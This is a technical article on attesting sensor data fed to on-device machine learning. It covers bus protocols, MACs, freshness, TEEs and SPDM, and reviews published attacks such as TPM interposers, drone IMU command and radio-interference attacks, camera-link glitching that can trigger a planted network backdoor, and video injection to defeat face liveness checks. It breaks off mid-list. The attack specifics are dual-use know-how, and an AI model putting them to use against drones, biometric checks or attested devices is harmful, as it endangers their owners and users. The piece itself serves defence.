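# Attesting sensor inputs to on-device machine learning

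## How a sensor reading reaches a model, and what attestation can say about it

On-device machine learning means running a trained model on the device that collects the data, such as a phone, a car or the microcontroller in a medical patch, rather than on a server. The model takes its input from a buffer, a stretch of memory that other hardware and software have filled. An ordinary buffer doesn't record where its data came from, so if malware writes a plausible heart trace into it, the model processes the fake as it would a real one.

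Attestation is a signed or keyed statement by trusted hardware or software about a device's state or actions, which someone else can check. The technique is older than on-device models. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference document on the subject, gives the example of a bank whose systems refuse to transact with a computer that is not known to be in a good state. Attesting sensor inputs extends the idea from the computer to the data it works on. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) motivate *VECODI*, a system for verifiable inference on small processors, with two high-stakes cases: a vehicle that brakes when a model detects a pedestrian, and a heart monitor whose output prompts treatment.

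Asokan and Paverd open their tutorial *Remote Attestation* with a message that reports a temperature of 23.5 °C and a timestamp. They ask what the message means, first on its own and then if it arrived over an authenticated, integrity-protected channel. The channel stops people on the network from altering the number, but malware on the thermometer, or anyone with physical access to it, can still control the number. Following one reading from the sensor to the model shows how many places there are to interfere with it.

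### The path of one reading

A phone uses an accelerometer to detect which way up it is. Analog Devices' *ADXL343* data sheet describes a typical one. Polysilicon springs hold a tiny mass above a silicon wafer. When the chip accelerates, the mass shifts, and plates attached to it move relative to fixed plates, which unbalances a pair of capacitors. This structure is the transducer, which turns a physical quantity into an electrical one. An analogue-to-digital converter then turns that signal into a whole number. At full resolution, one unit stands for about 3.9 thousandths of a g (the acceleration of gravity), so a chip lying flat on a table should report about 256 on its vertical axis.

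The chip keeps the result in registers, small numbered storage cells that the processor can read. Six of them, numbered 0x32 to 0x37 in hexadecimal, hold two bytes for each of the three axes. The chip can also queue up to 32 samples ahead of these registers, so a reading may be old by the time software fetches it. At 100 samples a second, a full queue spans about a third of a second. In one mode, the chip stops collecting once the queue is full, and the old samples stay there until software reads them.

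The bytes cross a serial bus, usually I2C or SPI, to a bus controller on the processor's side. OpenTitan's *I2C HWIP Technical Specification*, from an open-source chip design project, describes one as a simple set of registers plus a state machine that drives the pins, so the processor doesn't have to. The processor can then copy the bytes from the controller into memory, or a direct memory access (DMA) engine can move them without the processor's involvement. Texas Instruments, for example, gives the I2C block on one of its chips separate DMA events for transmitting and receiving. DMA matters for security because it is a second way into memory. Noori and Shepherd (2026), in *SensorGuard-RV*, a hardware design for protecting accelerometer data, point out that the standard memory protection on RISC-V processors doesn't check DMA transfers.

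The driver, the part of the operating system that handles the sensor, joins each pair of bytes into a signed number, converts it to physical units and puts it in a buffer. Preprocessing code then cuts the stream into windows of perhaps two seconds and rescales the values. The model, such as a fall detector, receives these values as an array and produces a label. From the analog-to-digital converter onwards, the reading is only data, so any stage that can write it can also replace it.

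A camera follows the same outline at a much higher data rate. Frames travel from the image sensor to the processor over CSI-2, the MIPI Alliance's high-speed link, while a slower I2C-style channel carries settings such as exposure. Video at 1920 by 1080 pixels, ten bits per pixel and thirty frames per second takes about 620 million bits per second, roughly 1,500 times the capacity of I2C in its 400-kilobit mode. DMA therefore has to move the data, and any cryptography has to keep up with that rate.

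The image signal processor creates a difference that is harder to handle. Each raw pixel usually records a single colour, and this processor fills in the missing ones (demosaicing), corrects for the lens and adjusts the tones. Software then resizes the picture and passes it to an accelerator, a processor built for neural-network arithmetic. Hardly any of the bytes the model receives match those that left the sensor. A signature over the raw frame therefore won't verify against the model's input, and somebody has to vouch for the processing in between. Apple faced this problem with Apple Reference Image, its scheme for proving where a photograph came from. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the image sensor signs the raw frame, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers check that signature and then develop the picture in attested software.

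### What an I2C read establishes

NXP Semiconductors' *I2C-bus specification and user manual* (2021) defines a bus on which all chips share two wires, one for data and one for the clock. The controller starts each transfer and supplies the clock, and the chip it addresses is called the target. The table shows an error-free read of all six data registers from an ADXL343 that is lying flat, at address 0x53. The sequence is the block read described in *The SMBus Protocol*, from the Linux kernel documentation. SMBus is closely related to I2C and has a fixed set of commands.

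| Step | On the data line | Which end drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Data falls while the clock is high | Controller |
| Address and write bit | 0xA6 (0x53 followed by a 0) | Controller |
| Acknowledge | Low | Whichever chip answers to 0x53 |
| Register number | 0x32 | Controller |
| Acknowledge | Low | Target |
| Repeated start | Data falls while the clock is high | Controller |
| Address and read bit | 0xA7 (0x53 followed by a 1) | Controller |
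| Acknowledge | Low | Target |
| Data | 00 00 00 00 00 01 | Target; the controller acknowledges the first five bytes |
| Not acknowledge, then stop | High; then data rises while the clock is high | Controller |

The last two data bytes, low byte first, make 0x0100, which is 256, or one g.

The step in the third row would have to establish the sensor's identity, but it does not. Texas Instruments (2018) explains in the data sheet for a converter chip that every chip on the bus compares the address with its own, and the one that matches pulls the data line low. Analog Devices prints the ADXL343's address in its data sheet, and every ADXL343 with a certain pin grounded answers to it. A microcontroller can be programmed to answer to the same address with a few lines of code. Any chip can pull the shared line low, and the controller cannot detect which one did. NXP advertises that designers can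 add or remove chips without affecting the rest of the circuit, which also makes it easier to add one without permission.

Many sensors also have an identification register. On the ADXL343, register 0x00 always returns 0xE5. Analog Devices' *AN-1077*, a quick-start guide to the related ADXL345, recommends reading that register to confirm that the wiring and commands are correct. The ADXL345 also returns 0xE5, so the value cannot distinguish two products from the same manufacturer, let alone individual units.

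### Checksums, tags and signatures

SMBus has an optional error check, a single byte sent just before the stop. The byte is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). To compute it, the sender treats the message as a polynomial with binary coefficients, divides it by a fixed polynomial and takes the remainder. If noise flips one bit, the remainder always changes. Random data passes the check about one time in 256.

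That protects reasonably well against a loose connector, but not against a person, because the formula is public and uses no key. Anyone who changes the reading can compute the matching remainder, without needing to know the original reading. This CRC is linear, so for messages of equal length CRC(m ⊕ d) = CRC(m) ⊕ CRC(d), where ⊕ means flipping the bits of one value wherever the other has a 1. To flip a chosen pattern of bits d in the reading, the attacker also flips the pattern CRC(d) in the check byte.

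A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key K that the sensor and processor share. The sensor sends each reading m with a short tag, MAC(K, m). The processor recomputes the tag and discards the reading if the two differ. If the MAC is sound, an attacker who changes the 256 to a 0 without knowing K can do no better than guess the new tag, and a guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Authenticated encryption gives the same protection and also hides the reading. The overhead is noticeable for small readings. In SensorGuard-RV, four bytes of accelerometer data become a 24-byte packet, of which 16 bytes are the tag.

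The sensor and the processor both hold K, so either could have made the tag. The tag is enough for the processor's own check, but it can't prove to an insurer that a crash recording came from the sensor, because the car's processor could have tagged anything. A digital signature solves this with a key pair. The private key signs, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. In Apple's scheme, as Husain and Nguyen describe it, the camera sensor generates its own key pair during manufacture, Apple certifies the public key, and according to Apple the private key never leaves the sensor. Signatures take much more computation than MACs, which is a drawback for a cheap sensor that produces hundreds of readings a second.

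Either tool supports sensor authentication, a check that the component on the other end of a link holds a secret issued to an expected sensor. The processor sends a random number, and the component returns a tag or signature over it. An impostor that knows only the address 0x53 cannot produce a valid tag or signature.

### Freshness

Because a valid tag stays valid, an attacker can record readings and tags from a parked car and replay them while the car is moving, and every tag will verify. Freshness is the assurance that a reading is new and not replayed.

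The simplest defence is a counter: the sender numbers each reading inside the protected data, and the receiver refuses any number that is not higher than the last. SensorGuard-RV adds a random value that its hardware generates after each restart, so that packets from before the restart fail as well. Noori and Shepherd note that sequence numbers establish "the order of acquisitions, not their age". In their measurements, the protected path could handle 19,015 requests a second, while the accelerometer was set to produce a new measurement 100 times a second. About 190 packets in a row could therefore carry the same measurement, each with a new and valid number.

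A second method is a nonce, a random number that the receiver picks and the sender must include in what it signs. A matching nonce shows that the signing happened after the receiver picked the number, but not when the sensor took the measurement. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values may be much older than the signature. For example, a sample may have been waiting in the accelerometer's queue. Timestamps could show when the measurement was taken, but they need a trustworthy clock at the point of measurement, and the same document notes that many protected environments have only an external clock, which they cannot trust.

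### Protected code and remote attestation

All these checks need somewhere safe to run. If the MAC key sits in ordinary memory, malware that controls the operating system can read it and tag fabricated data. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system. Arm's TrustZone-M, the version for microcontrollers, divides memory and peripherals into a Secure World and a Normal World, and code in the Normal World can enter the Secure World only at designated points. If a thermostat keeps its key in the Secure World, its main program can request a tag check and receive the result without access to the key. But Kiri and colleagues put the secure memory of such chips at tens of kilobytes and say that even compact models need orders of magnitude more.

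Moving code into a TEE also enlarges the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. An inference library inside the TEE joins the TCB, and a bug in it can expose the keys stored next to it. Noori and Shepherd also include the accelerometer and its wiring on the circuit board in their design's TCB. The accelerometer in their prototype has no key, so its data crosses the SPI bus unencrypted, and encryption starts only on the processor's side. The design does not claim to stop an attacker who tampers with those few centimetres of wiring.

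Remote attestation gives a distant party evidence of what software a device is running. Suppose a heating system uses readings from the thermometer in Asokan and Paverd's example. The thermometer is the attester. A verifier, the party that checks attestation evidence and decides whether to rely on it, sends the thermometer a nonce. Protected code on the thermometer computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the installed firmware and signs it together with the nonce to produce the evidence. The verifier checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer vouches for, compares the hash with a known-good value, and sends its result to the heating system, known in the standard vocabulary as the relying party. SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, standardises a similar exchange between components inside one machine.

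The verifier learns which software is installed but must still infer how it behaves. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this gap by putting two image-processing programs on a list of approved software and running both on 27 photographs. Both passed the same attestation checks and returned byte-identical files, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which the researchers could reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel image it had processed. This was a local simulation with a stand-in for the hardware key, so it isn't evidence of what Apple's servers do, but the same reasoning applies to a sensor driver with an unnoticed flaw. Ordinary attestation also doesn't show what the device computes afterwards. Proof of execution addresses this by tying evidence to one completed run of a named piece of code and its output.

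### Five separate claims

"The input is authentic" can mean at least five things, and a system may deliver some of them without the others.

Cryptography can check whether the sensor is the expected one if someone issued it a key and kept a record of that key. A correct answer to a cryptographic challenge shows that the holder of the key is present. A genuine camera would therefore still pass if someone moved it from a car to a laboratory.

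MACs and signatures are good at detecting changes to data in transit, but only between the point where one device computes the tag and the point where another checks it. If malware overwrites the buffer after the driver checks the tag, the model gets the wrong numbers even though every check succeeded. Those two endpoints are the first thing to look for in any design. In SensorGuard-RV they are the acquisition hardware and a processor register, so the protection does not cover the sensor's wires or anything the program later does with the reading.

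Counters, nonces and trustworthy clocks can support a claim that sensor data is fresh by putting limits on its age or order. The acceptable age depends on the use. A minute's delay is acceptable for a thermostat but far too long for a brake.

Showing that the stated model used the data requires evidence that connects a particular input, model and output. Attested code running in a protected environment can supply this evidence, as can a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier confirm that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it. In *ZK-SenseLM* (2025), a design for sensing people and activity through radio signals, the device proves that an action followed from an input x under a registered model, without disclosing x or the model. The proof does not cover where x came from, so a device that invents x and runs the registered model on it faithfully can still produce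 a valid proof. *ZK-SenseLM* assumes that the device follows the protocol.

The fifth claim, that the reading is true of the world, cannot be proved by cryptography. An accelerometer measures the displacement of a small mass, which is usually, but not always, caused by acceleration. The ADXL343, for example, has a self-test feature: when software sets one bit, an electrostatic force moves the sensing element as acceleration would, and the x-axis output jumps by between 0.2 and 2.1 g while the chip lies still on the bench. If the device signs that reading, numbers it and delivers it intact to the right model, the other four claims all hold. Evidence for the fifth has to come from elsewhere, such as a second sensor that works on a different principle.

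### Where an attacker may stand

The attacker's position determines which claims fail. The table assumes a fairly ambitious design, in which the sensor itself tags and numbers every reading and a TEE checks the tags and runs the model.

| Position | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In the scene | A photograph held up to a face-recognition camera, or sound that shakes an accelerometer's mass | All checks pass on a misleading reading |
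| In the sensor | Altered firmware, or a copied key | All checks pass, because the tags come from the genuine key |
| On the bus | An interposer, a device between sensor and processor that can read, change or replace messages | Changed and replayed readings fail; the attacker can still block or delay them |
| In the operating system | Malware that swaps the contents of a buffer | The swap fails if it comes before the TEE's check, and cannot reach data inside the TEE after it |
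| In the trusted code | A bug in the TEE's own software | The attacker can use the keys and produce any evidence at all |

Researchers mostly work on the third and fourth rows. Noori and Shepherd exclude physical attacks on the sensor or board, as well as manipulation of the quantity the sensor measures. Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks such as invasive hardware modification and assume the code in the Secure World has no vulnerabilities. These exclusions are normal, and a buyer of such a system should know about them.

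The rows are also not independent, mainly because of configuration. The ADXL345 has an offset register for each axis, and the chip adds its contents to every measurement. The register holds a signed eight-bit number in steps of about 15.6 thousandths of a g, so any software or bus device that can write to it can shift all later readings on that axis by nearly 2 g. If the sensor computes its tag after adding the offset, the shifted reading still carries a valid tag. To address this, SensorGuard-RV has trusted firmware configure the sensor once, then gives fixed hardware control of it until the next reset.

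Most sensors on the market fall far short of the design in the table. The ADXL343, for example, holds no key and computes no tag. The third row would be different for a board with that chip, because an interposer can change or replay any reading and the bus has no way to detect it.

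## Attack experiments on the link between sensor and processor

Researchers have attacked buses like these with interposers, other chips on the same wires and radio transmitters. One of the most instructive experiments targeted a chip designed to produce attestation evidence. The experiment did not involve a sensor, and the chip worked correctly throughout.

### A security chip fed false measurements

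A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security processor in many PCs and servers. While the computer starts, each stage of the boot software hashes the next stage and sends the result, called a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM then updates a register by the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Malware that runs later can send further measurements, but it can't steer the register to a chosen value, because that would mean running H backwards. Only a reset of the TPM clears the register. A remote verifier can send a nonce and receive a quote, which is a signed report of the register values.

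*TPM Genie* (Boone, 2018) showed that this rule does not protect against an attacker who controls the wires. Boone built an interposer for the I2C bus between the main processor and the TPM. Suppose the original firmware hashes to m and a tampered version to m′. The processor sends m′, the interposer replaces those 20 bytes with m, and the TPM computes H(old value ‖ m), as it would on a clean machine. A verifier that asks for a quote then gets a genuine signature over a fresh nonce and the expected values, even though the computer is running tampered firmware.

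The attacker needs only brief physical access. Many TPMs sit on a small card that plugs into the main board, and Boone estimates that a practised person could fit an interposer there in seconds.

The interposer could also replace the TPM's random numbers on their way to the processor, which would weaken any cryptography that depends on them. It crashed the Linux kernel by changing a length field in one reply. In a short review of open-source drivers and boot software, NCC Group found more than 30 memory errors, many of them in code that used a length received over the bus without checking it. A sensor driver with the same mistake would give an attacker on the bus a way into the operating system.

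As a defence, the TPM specification lets the processor and the TPM open a session in which each message carries an HMAC, a MAC built from a hash function. But sessions were optional for the commands that record measurements and fetch random numbers, and in the implementations NCC Group surveyed, developers generally left them out wherever they could. The boot program tboot put an HMAC on some commands but never checked the one on the reply. Linux used sessions to seal and unseal secrets, but it got its nonces from the TPM's random number generator, over the bus that the interposer controlled.

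Setting up the session was another weak point. The processor encrypts a shared secret with the TPM's public key, so an interposer that substitutes its own public key can read the secret and forge every later HMAC. Some manufacturers issue certificates that would expose the swap, but NCC Group found no driver that checked them. A sensor with a MAC has the same dependency, because someone has to establish who holds the other copy of the key before the first reading.

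Boone left implementing the theft of the session secret to future work. The prototype worked only on I2C, while most TPMs use a different bus. Boone thought faster buses might need faster hardware.

### The dispute among Linux developers

*Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security* (Bottomley, 2018) proposed that Linux protect its TPM traffic with HMACs and encryption. In the same mailing-list discussion, Jason Gunthorpe objected that an attacker with the board in hand could unsolder the TPM, attach it to a test rig and feed it any measurements. Gunthorpe argued that the threat model had always assumed a secure link between the TPM and the processor, so adding cryptography to that link made little sense.

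Bottomley replied that the TPM was not designed to resist attacks on the secrets inside the chip, but that it was supposed to protect information on its way in and out. With the proposed HMACs, the kernel's own measurements either reach the register or the kernel sees an error. An attacker can still add measurements unnoticed, which spoils the register without bringing it to the expected value. An attacker can also reset the TPM and send it a complete false history, and the proposal aimed only to make that reset detectable. Gunthorpe did accept that eavesdropping was worth preventing, since attaching a listening device is much less invasive than replacing traffic.

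For sensors, whether Gunthorpe's assumption holds depends on who the attacker is. A car's owner has little reason to put an interposer on the camera that controls the brakes. But the assumption fails when someone wants to fool a face check on their own phone or support an insurance claim with a fabricated crash recording, because that person owns the board and can take as long as they need.

Bottomley also warned that an attacker might not need physical access to the bus, because research seemed to be moving towards hacking devices already on it and using them as interposers.

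### One message to a drone's sensor

A later experiment on drones used a device of that kind. To stay level, a drone takes hundreds of readings a second from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a chip that contains an accelerometer and a gyroscope. The flight software passes these readings to an extended Kalman filter, which uses them to predict the drone's position and tilt, then corrects the prediction with data from slower sensors such as GPS and the barometer.

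Earlier attacks on drone sensors had to keep forging or disturbing the readings. Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuSense*, instead changed the sensor's settings, which any device on the bus can write to. One write can put the IMU into its power-saving mode or lower its sampling rate, and the change persists after the attacker has gone.

The researchers delivered the write in two ways, both on a bench with a Raspberry Pi computer and an IMU. In the local version, another chip on the I2C bus waited until the bus was idle, took over as controller and sent the command. In the remote version, an antenna 10 centimetres away, with a 3-watt amplifier, flipped bits in a command that the Raspberry Pi was already sending. The remote version therefore needs precise timing and a suitable command to corrupt.

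They then suspended four IMU models on three flight controllers running ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. The sensors reacted quite differently.

| IMU | Output once suspended | Effect on ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| BMI055 | No accelerometer data; a constant near zero from the gyroscope | Reused the last accelerometer value and continued |
| BMI270 | Constants of about 14 g and 31 radians per second on every axis | Accepted them, and estimated that a drone lying on a table was flipping over |
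| ICM-42688-P | No data | Stopped estimating the drone's state |
| MPU6000 | Constants near zero from the gyroscope | Slowed its estimates from 400 to 100 a second |

State estimation stalls because ArduPilot's main loop waits for a new IMU sample before it continues. 81 tasks depend on that loop, including the check for whether the drone has crashed, so a slow or silent sensor holds up nearly everything else. In simulation, the drone became unstable when the sampling rate fell below 200 samples per second and crashed below 150. All four IMUs allow even lower rates.

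A small real drone, the Crazyflie, fell to the ground when the researchers suspended its IMU during a hover. The best-known result, a deviation of more than 30 metres, comes from simulation. There, a simulated drone flew straight ahead at a height of 50 metres and lost correct IMU data for one second, in 11 runs for each type of failure:

- When the sensor kept repeating its last value, ArduPilot's failsafe took about five seconds to trigger, and the drone landed safely every time. It strayed by an average of about 17 metres along the worst axis.
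- When the sensor returned the MPU6000's constants, the failsafe triggered after 1.2 seconds, but the drone still crashed every time, about 40 metres off course.
- When no data arrived, the drone crashed every time without triggering the failsafe, after straying 138 metres along one axis. This figure is the least certain, because the simulator can't advance without sensor data and the researchers had to approximate the condition with a reduced sampling rate.

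Erba and colleagues also trained a program to switch the attack on and off so that the simulated drone veered left or right without triggering the failsafe. The program had access to the drone's exact position and velocity at every step, which a real attacker would have to obtain by other means.

Monitoring the processor did not reveal the attack. The researchers rebuilt one check from M2MON, a security monitor that detects unusual patterns in the processor's access to peripherals. The check's accuracy was 0.999988 in normal operation and 0.0002 with the IMU suspended. The processor still requested readings at the usual rate, so its access pattern looked normal.

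### Why protecting the readings is not enough

Tags on the IMU's readings would not have stopped this attack. A sensor with the wrong settings would still put valid tags on its output, as it would with a changed offset register. That output could be the 14 g reading from a suspended BMI270 or an old measurement in a new packet. If the sensor sends nothing, the processor has no tag to check.

Commands therefore need protection as well. The sensor could require a tag on every write, or accept settings once after it starts and then lock them. Erba and colleagues suggest both, but note that authentication uses computation and power and cannot be added to chips already in use. A sensor could also include its current settings in each tagged packet, so that the processor would detect the first reading taken under the wrong settings.

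On existing hardware, software can periodically read the settings back. ArduPilot already does this for some sensors, to detect chips that lose their settings when the supply voltage dips. But it runs the check only when new data arrives, so a suspended sensor, which sends nothing, never triggers it. Erba and colleagues propose running the check independently of new data, which would add traffic to a busy bus. This would catch an attacker who sends one command and leaves, but not an interposer, which can return the expected settings whenever the processor reads them.

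### Disrupting the bus by radio

ConfuSense needs a working bus because the sensor has to decode the malicious command. An attacker who only wants to bring a drone down can use a cruder method. In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* (2023), Jang, Cho and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to corrupt the data passing between the IMU and the processor.

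Digital signals tolerate weak interference. On the I2C bus in these experiments, a signal changed from 1 to 0 only when it fell below 0.9 volts, and from 0 to 1 only when it rose above 2.3 volts. Stronger interference flips bits. A flip on the data line changes a value or an address, while a flip on the clock line changes when the receiver samples the data and can corrupt everything that follows. SPI was also vulnerable, partly because it uses a separate wire to signal when a sensor should read the bus.

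The researchers wrapped parts of the circuit in foil to find where the interference got in. Covering the sensor and the wires made no difference, but covering part of the processor's board stopped the effect, so the board was acting as an antenna. Each board model was most vulnerable at a particular frequency, whichever IMU they attached. Sound attacks, by contrast, have to match the resonant frequency of the particular sensor's moving parts.

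| Target | Power | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-built drone | 0.1 W | 0.84 m | Badly corrupted IMU readings |
| Self-built drone, hovering in a test frame | 12.6 W | 2.4 m | A rotor stopped and the drone lost control |
| Pixhawk4 flight controller | 10 W | 0.1 m | SPI errors and a lasting loss of the data link |
| Pixhawk4 flight controller | 100 W | 0.5 m | Corrupted IMU readings |
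| DJI Mavic Pro board | 21 W | 0.1 m | 1.44 V induced on the bus |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others. The researchers could not watch the DJI drone's readings while measuring its bus, so they inferred the effect from the Pixhawk4, whose readings became corrupted when they applied the same voltage by wire. The paper also reports only the power at which an effect appeared, not how often it appeared over repeated trials.

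Jang and colleagues did no long-range test, which would have required government permission. They fitted a curve to an antenna simulation and got P = 320d² − 615d + 346, where d is the distance in metres and P is the attack power in milliwatts for a small Arduino hobby board. The Pixhawk4 and DJI boards needed 47 and 98 times as much. At 100 metres, this gives about 3 kilowatts for the Arduino, 148 for the Pixhawk4 and 311 for the DJI. These estimates may well be too low, because the curve gives 0.7 watts at 2.4 metres, while the paper elsewhere gives 12.6 watts for that distance.

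At close range, a real drone's rotor commands went wrong within 25 milliseconds of the first corrupted readings, which left very little time to react. One of the published detectors the researchers considered needs an extra 200 milliseconds of processing. Metal shielding works, but it traps heat, can block the drone's own radio and disturbs its magnetometer.

### Interference on camera links

Jang and colleagues also held a coil about three centimetres from four cameras, which either froze or produced corrupted images. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) shows how a brief disturbance on a camera link can spoil much of an image.

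The pixels of a colour image sensor lie under a mosaic of filters. One row alternates between blue and green, and the next between green and red. A Raspberry Pi checks each line of pixels for transmission errors and discards any line that fails, which moves all the lines below it up by one. The processor then decodes blue-green rows as green-red and the reverse. The picture below the missing line usually turns purple, until a second missing line restores the order. The researchers could choose the position, width and number of the purple bands by timing the interference to the camera's frames.

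The researchers produced such bands in eight camera systems, including dashboard cameras and a phone in their original cases. The maximum distance was 30 centimetres, and in the main comparison most cameras were vulnerable only within a few centimetres. To measure the effect on models, the researchers pointed three cameras at a monitor showing 100 driving scenes and passed the images to four object detectors. A single band changed the output in 82.7% to 98.5% of attacks, depending on the detector. This measure is generous because it counts an attack as successful if any object disappeared, appeared or changed its label. Hiding objects was much easier than changing their labels (77.2% against 27.8%), and the study includes only preliminary work on attacks that target a particular object.

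The interference can also trigger a backdoor in a neural network. *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack* (Oyama, Okura and colleagues, 2023) starts from a network that someone has trained to misclassify any image containing a certain mark. Attackers usually put the mark on a physical object, where its size and position vary from photo to photo. Injecting the mark on the camera link avoids this variation, but the attacker must have tampered with the model beforehand.

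*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) proposes a way to detect such interference without keys. Some pixels on an image sensor sit under a light-blocking shield but are otherwise identical to the rest. Light can't reach them, so an unexpected signal there points to another cause. The researchers injected signals into the cable between an image sensor and a Raspberry Pi, by default at 3 watts from 5 centimetres away. Most commercial sensors don't give users access to the shielded pixels, so manufacturers would have to make them available first.

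### Feeding a processor synthetic video

An attacker with access to the connector can replace the real picture altogether, rather than just damage it with interference. Commercially available HDMI-to-CSI-2 adapters convert the video signal that a computer sends to its monitor to the format an image sensor uses. The processor then receives well-formed frames with correct checksums on the pins where it expects its camera. Standard CSI-2 carries no proof of origin, so nothing in the frames shows that they came from a computer rather than the camera.

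Chen, Ma and Ma of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab demonstrated this in *Biometric Authentication Under Threat* at the Black Hat security conference in 2019. They connected such an adapter to an Android development board and made a PC's video output appear as the board's own camera. They wanted to defeat liveness detection, the part of a face check that tries to confirm that a live person is present, for example by asking the user to nod or blink. Holding a screen up to a camera can give the attack away, because the picture loses colour and sharpness and shows the screen's texture. Injected video avoids these problems, and an app that looks for emulators or modified software finds no trace of it because the phone's software is unchanged.

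The attacker doesn't need the victim's phone either. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who copies the identifying details of the victim's device, for example with a malicious app, and then runs the face check on their own hardware. Their first recommendation against video injection is to authenticate the camera.

Their slides describe a demonstration but give no success rates. A development board is also an easier target than a phone, because its camera connector is exposed and its owner can configure the camera driver. In a sealed phone, the driver is set up for one particular image sensor, so the adapter would have to imitate that sensor's commands, resolution and timing.

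In *Signing Right Away*, Jang (2025) argues that an attacker could use an adapter to inject video into a trusted phone. An app that follows C2PA, a standard for signed records of a picture's origin, would then attach a valid signature to a video that no camera had recorded. The argument is sound, but Jang calls the attack practical because adapters are on sale, and reports no attempt to inject video into a phone. Hardware injection is also not the usual method. Biometric Update, a trade publication, lists virtual-camera programs and phone emulators among the common methods and says that hardware injection takes more expertise.

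### What a MAC would change

The table assumes that the two chips share a secret key, that every protected message carries a tag and a counter, and that the receiver discards any message that fails the check. For the TPM, "readings" means its replies to the processor.

| Attack | Tags on readings only | Tags on readings and commands |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped measurement (TPM Genie) | No effect on the attack, because the measurement travels in a command | The swap fails; the attacker can still block the command or reset the chip |
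| Malicious settings from another chip (ConfuSense) | No effect on the attack | The sensor rejects the command |
| Settings altered by radio (ConfuSense) | No effect on the attack | The sensor rejects the altered command, and the original is lost |
| Interference on a drone's sensor bus | Corrupted readings become missing readings | Corrupted commands also become missing commands |
| Interference on a camera link | Corrupted lines or frames become missing ones | The same |
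| Synthetic video through an adapter | The video fails the check, and the processor has no picture | The same |
| False length in a reply (TPM Genie) | No effect if the driver uses the length before it checks the tag | The same |

Discarding damaged data can be as unsafe as accepting it. GlitchHiker works because the receiver discards damaged lines and keeps processing the frame. If a camera tagged each line separately and the processor dropped only the lines that failed verification, the same purple bands would appear. The processor has to reject the whole frame, or at least keep the gap and mark it as missing data in the model's input.

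The problem is harder for a drone, because a flight controller that rejects every reading has no more data to use than one whose IMU has stopped sending data. In the ConfuSense simulations, the drone always crashed without triggering the failsafe when the IMU stopped sending data. The check for missing data therefore has to run on a timer independent of the sensor. The drone also needs a way to come down without its IMU, and Erba and colleagues mention a proposal to open a parachute as soon as the software detects an attack.

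## Published specifications for authenticating sensors and protecting their buses

A tag is only useful if the sensor and the processor share a secret key, and two chips from different manufacturers normally don't. Published standards specify how such chips can identify each other, agree on a key and use it to protect their messages. The most general is SPDM, from the industry association DMTF. The MIPI Alliance bases its camera protection on SPDM.

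### An SPDM session, step by step

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines version 1.4 of the protocol. Its messages come in pairs, a request and a response. In the table, the processor is the requester and the sensor is the responder.

| Exchange | What passes between the chips | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Version, capabilities and algorithms | The sensor lists what it supports, and the two chips settle on common algorithms | Nothing yet, because an interposer could have written the answers |
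| Certificates | The sensor sends a chain of certificates | A manufacturer vouches for a certain public key, but anyone could have copied the chain |
| Challenge | The processor sends a random number and the sensor returns a signature | Something with access to the private key answered after the processor picked the number |
| Measurements | The sensor sends signed hashes of its firmware or settings | The key holder reported these values |
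| Key exchange | The chips agree on a new secret, and the sensor signs the exchange | Only the key holder shares that secret with the processor |
| Finish | The processor sends a MAC over the exchange | Both chips have the same keys and saw the same messages |
| Protected session | The chips tag, and can also encrypt, what they send | Accepted messages come unaltered from the other end of the session |

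A certificate is a signed statement about who owns a public key. A chain of certificates starts with an authority that the processor already trusts and ends with the key that the sensor uses for signing. In the simplest arrangement, the sensor signs with its permanent key. Alternatively, the permanent key signs a certificate for a second key, which the sensor can derive partly from a hash of its firmware, so that modified firmware produces a different key. A manufacturer can also skip certificates and load the sensor's public key into the processor at the factory. DMTF strongly recommends a unique key for each device, because an attacker who extracted a shared key from one sensor could impersonate every sensor that uses it.

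The signature in the challenge step covers the earlier messages as well as the random number, so the opening messages can travel unprotected. If an interposer deletes the strongest algorithm from the sensor's list to force a weaker choice, the sensor signs a record that contains the original list, the processor checks the signature against the edited list, and the check fails. This protection requires the processor to send the challenge. DMTF recommends sending it before requesting measurements, because that request clears the running record and a signature might otherwise never cover the certificate messages.

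### What the measurements cover

An SPDM measurement is usually a hash of firmware or configuration data, though the sensor can also send the data itself. To request a signature, the processor includes a 32-byte nonce in its request. Unlike a TPM, which receives its measurements over the bus, an SPDM device measures itself, so an interposer can't alter signed measurements without invalidating the signature. The processor still has to rely on the device to measure itself correctly, which altered firmware may not do.

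A sensor can also report its debug state: whether a debugging connection is active, whether one has been active since the last reset, and whether anyone has used an invasive one since the device left manufacturing. This is useful because a debugger can change a running program without changing the stored firmware or its hash.

As with sensor readings, a new signature can cover an old measurement. Some devices produce new measurements only after the processor resets them. DMTF also lets manufacturers decide what most of the numbered measurements contain, so the processor needs a list from the manufacturer that gives the meaning and expected value of each one. SPDM has a category for configuration, but it doesn't require a motion sensor to include its sampling rate or power mode, the settings that ConfuSense changed.

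### Agreeing on a key in front of an attacker

DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) sets out the key exchange with ML-KEM, a recent algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers:

1. The processor generates a temporary key pair and sends the public key to the sensor.
2. The sensor picks a random value and uses the public key to turn it into a secret K and a ciphertext c. Only the temporary private key can recover K from c. The sensor derives the session keys from K.
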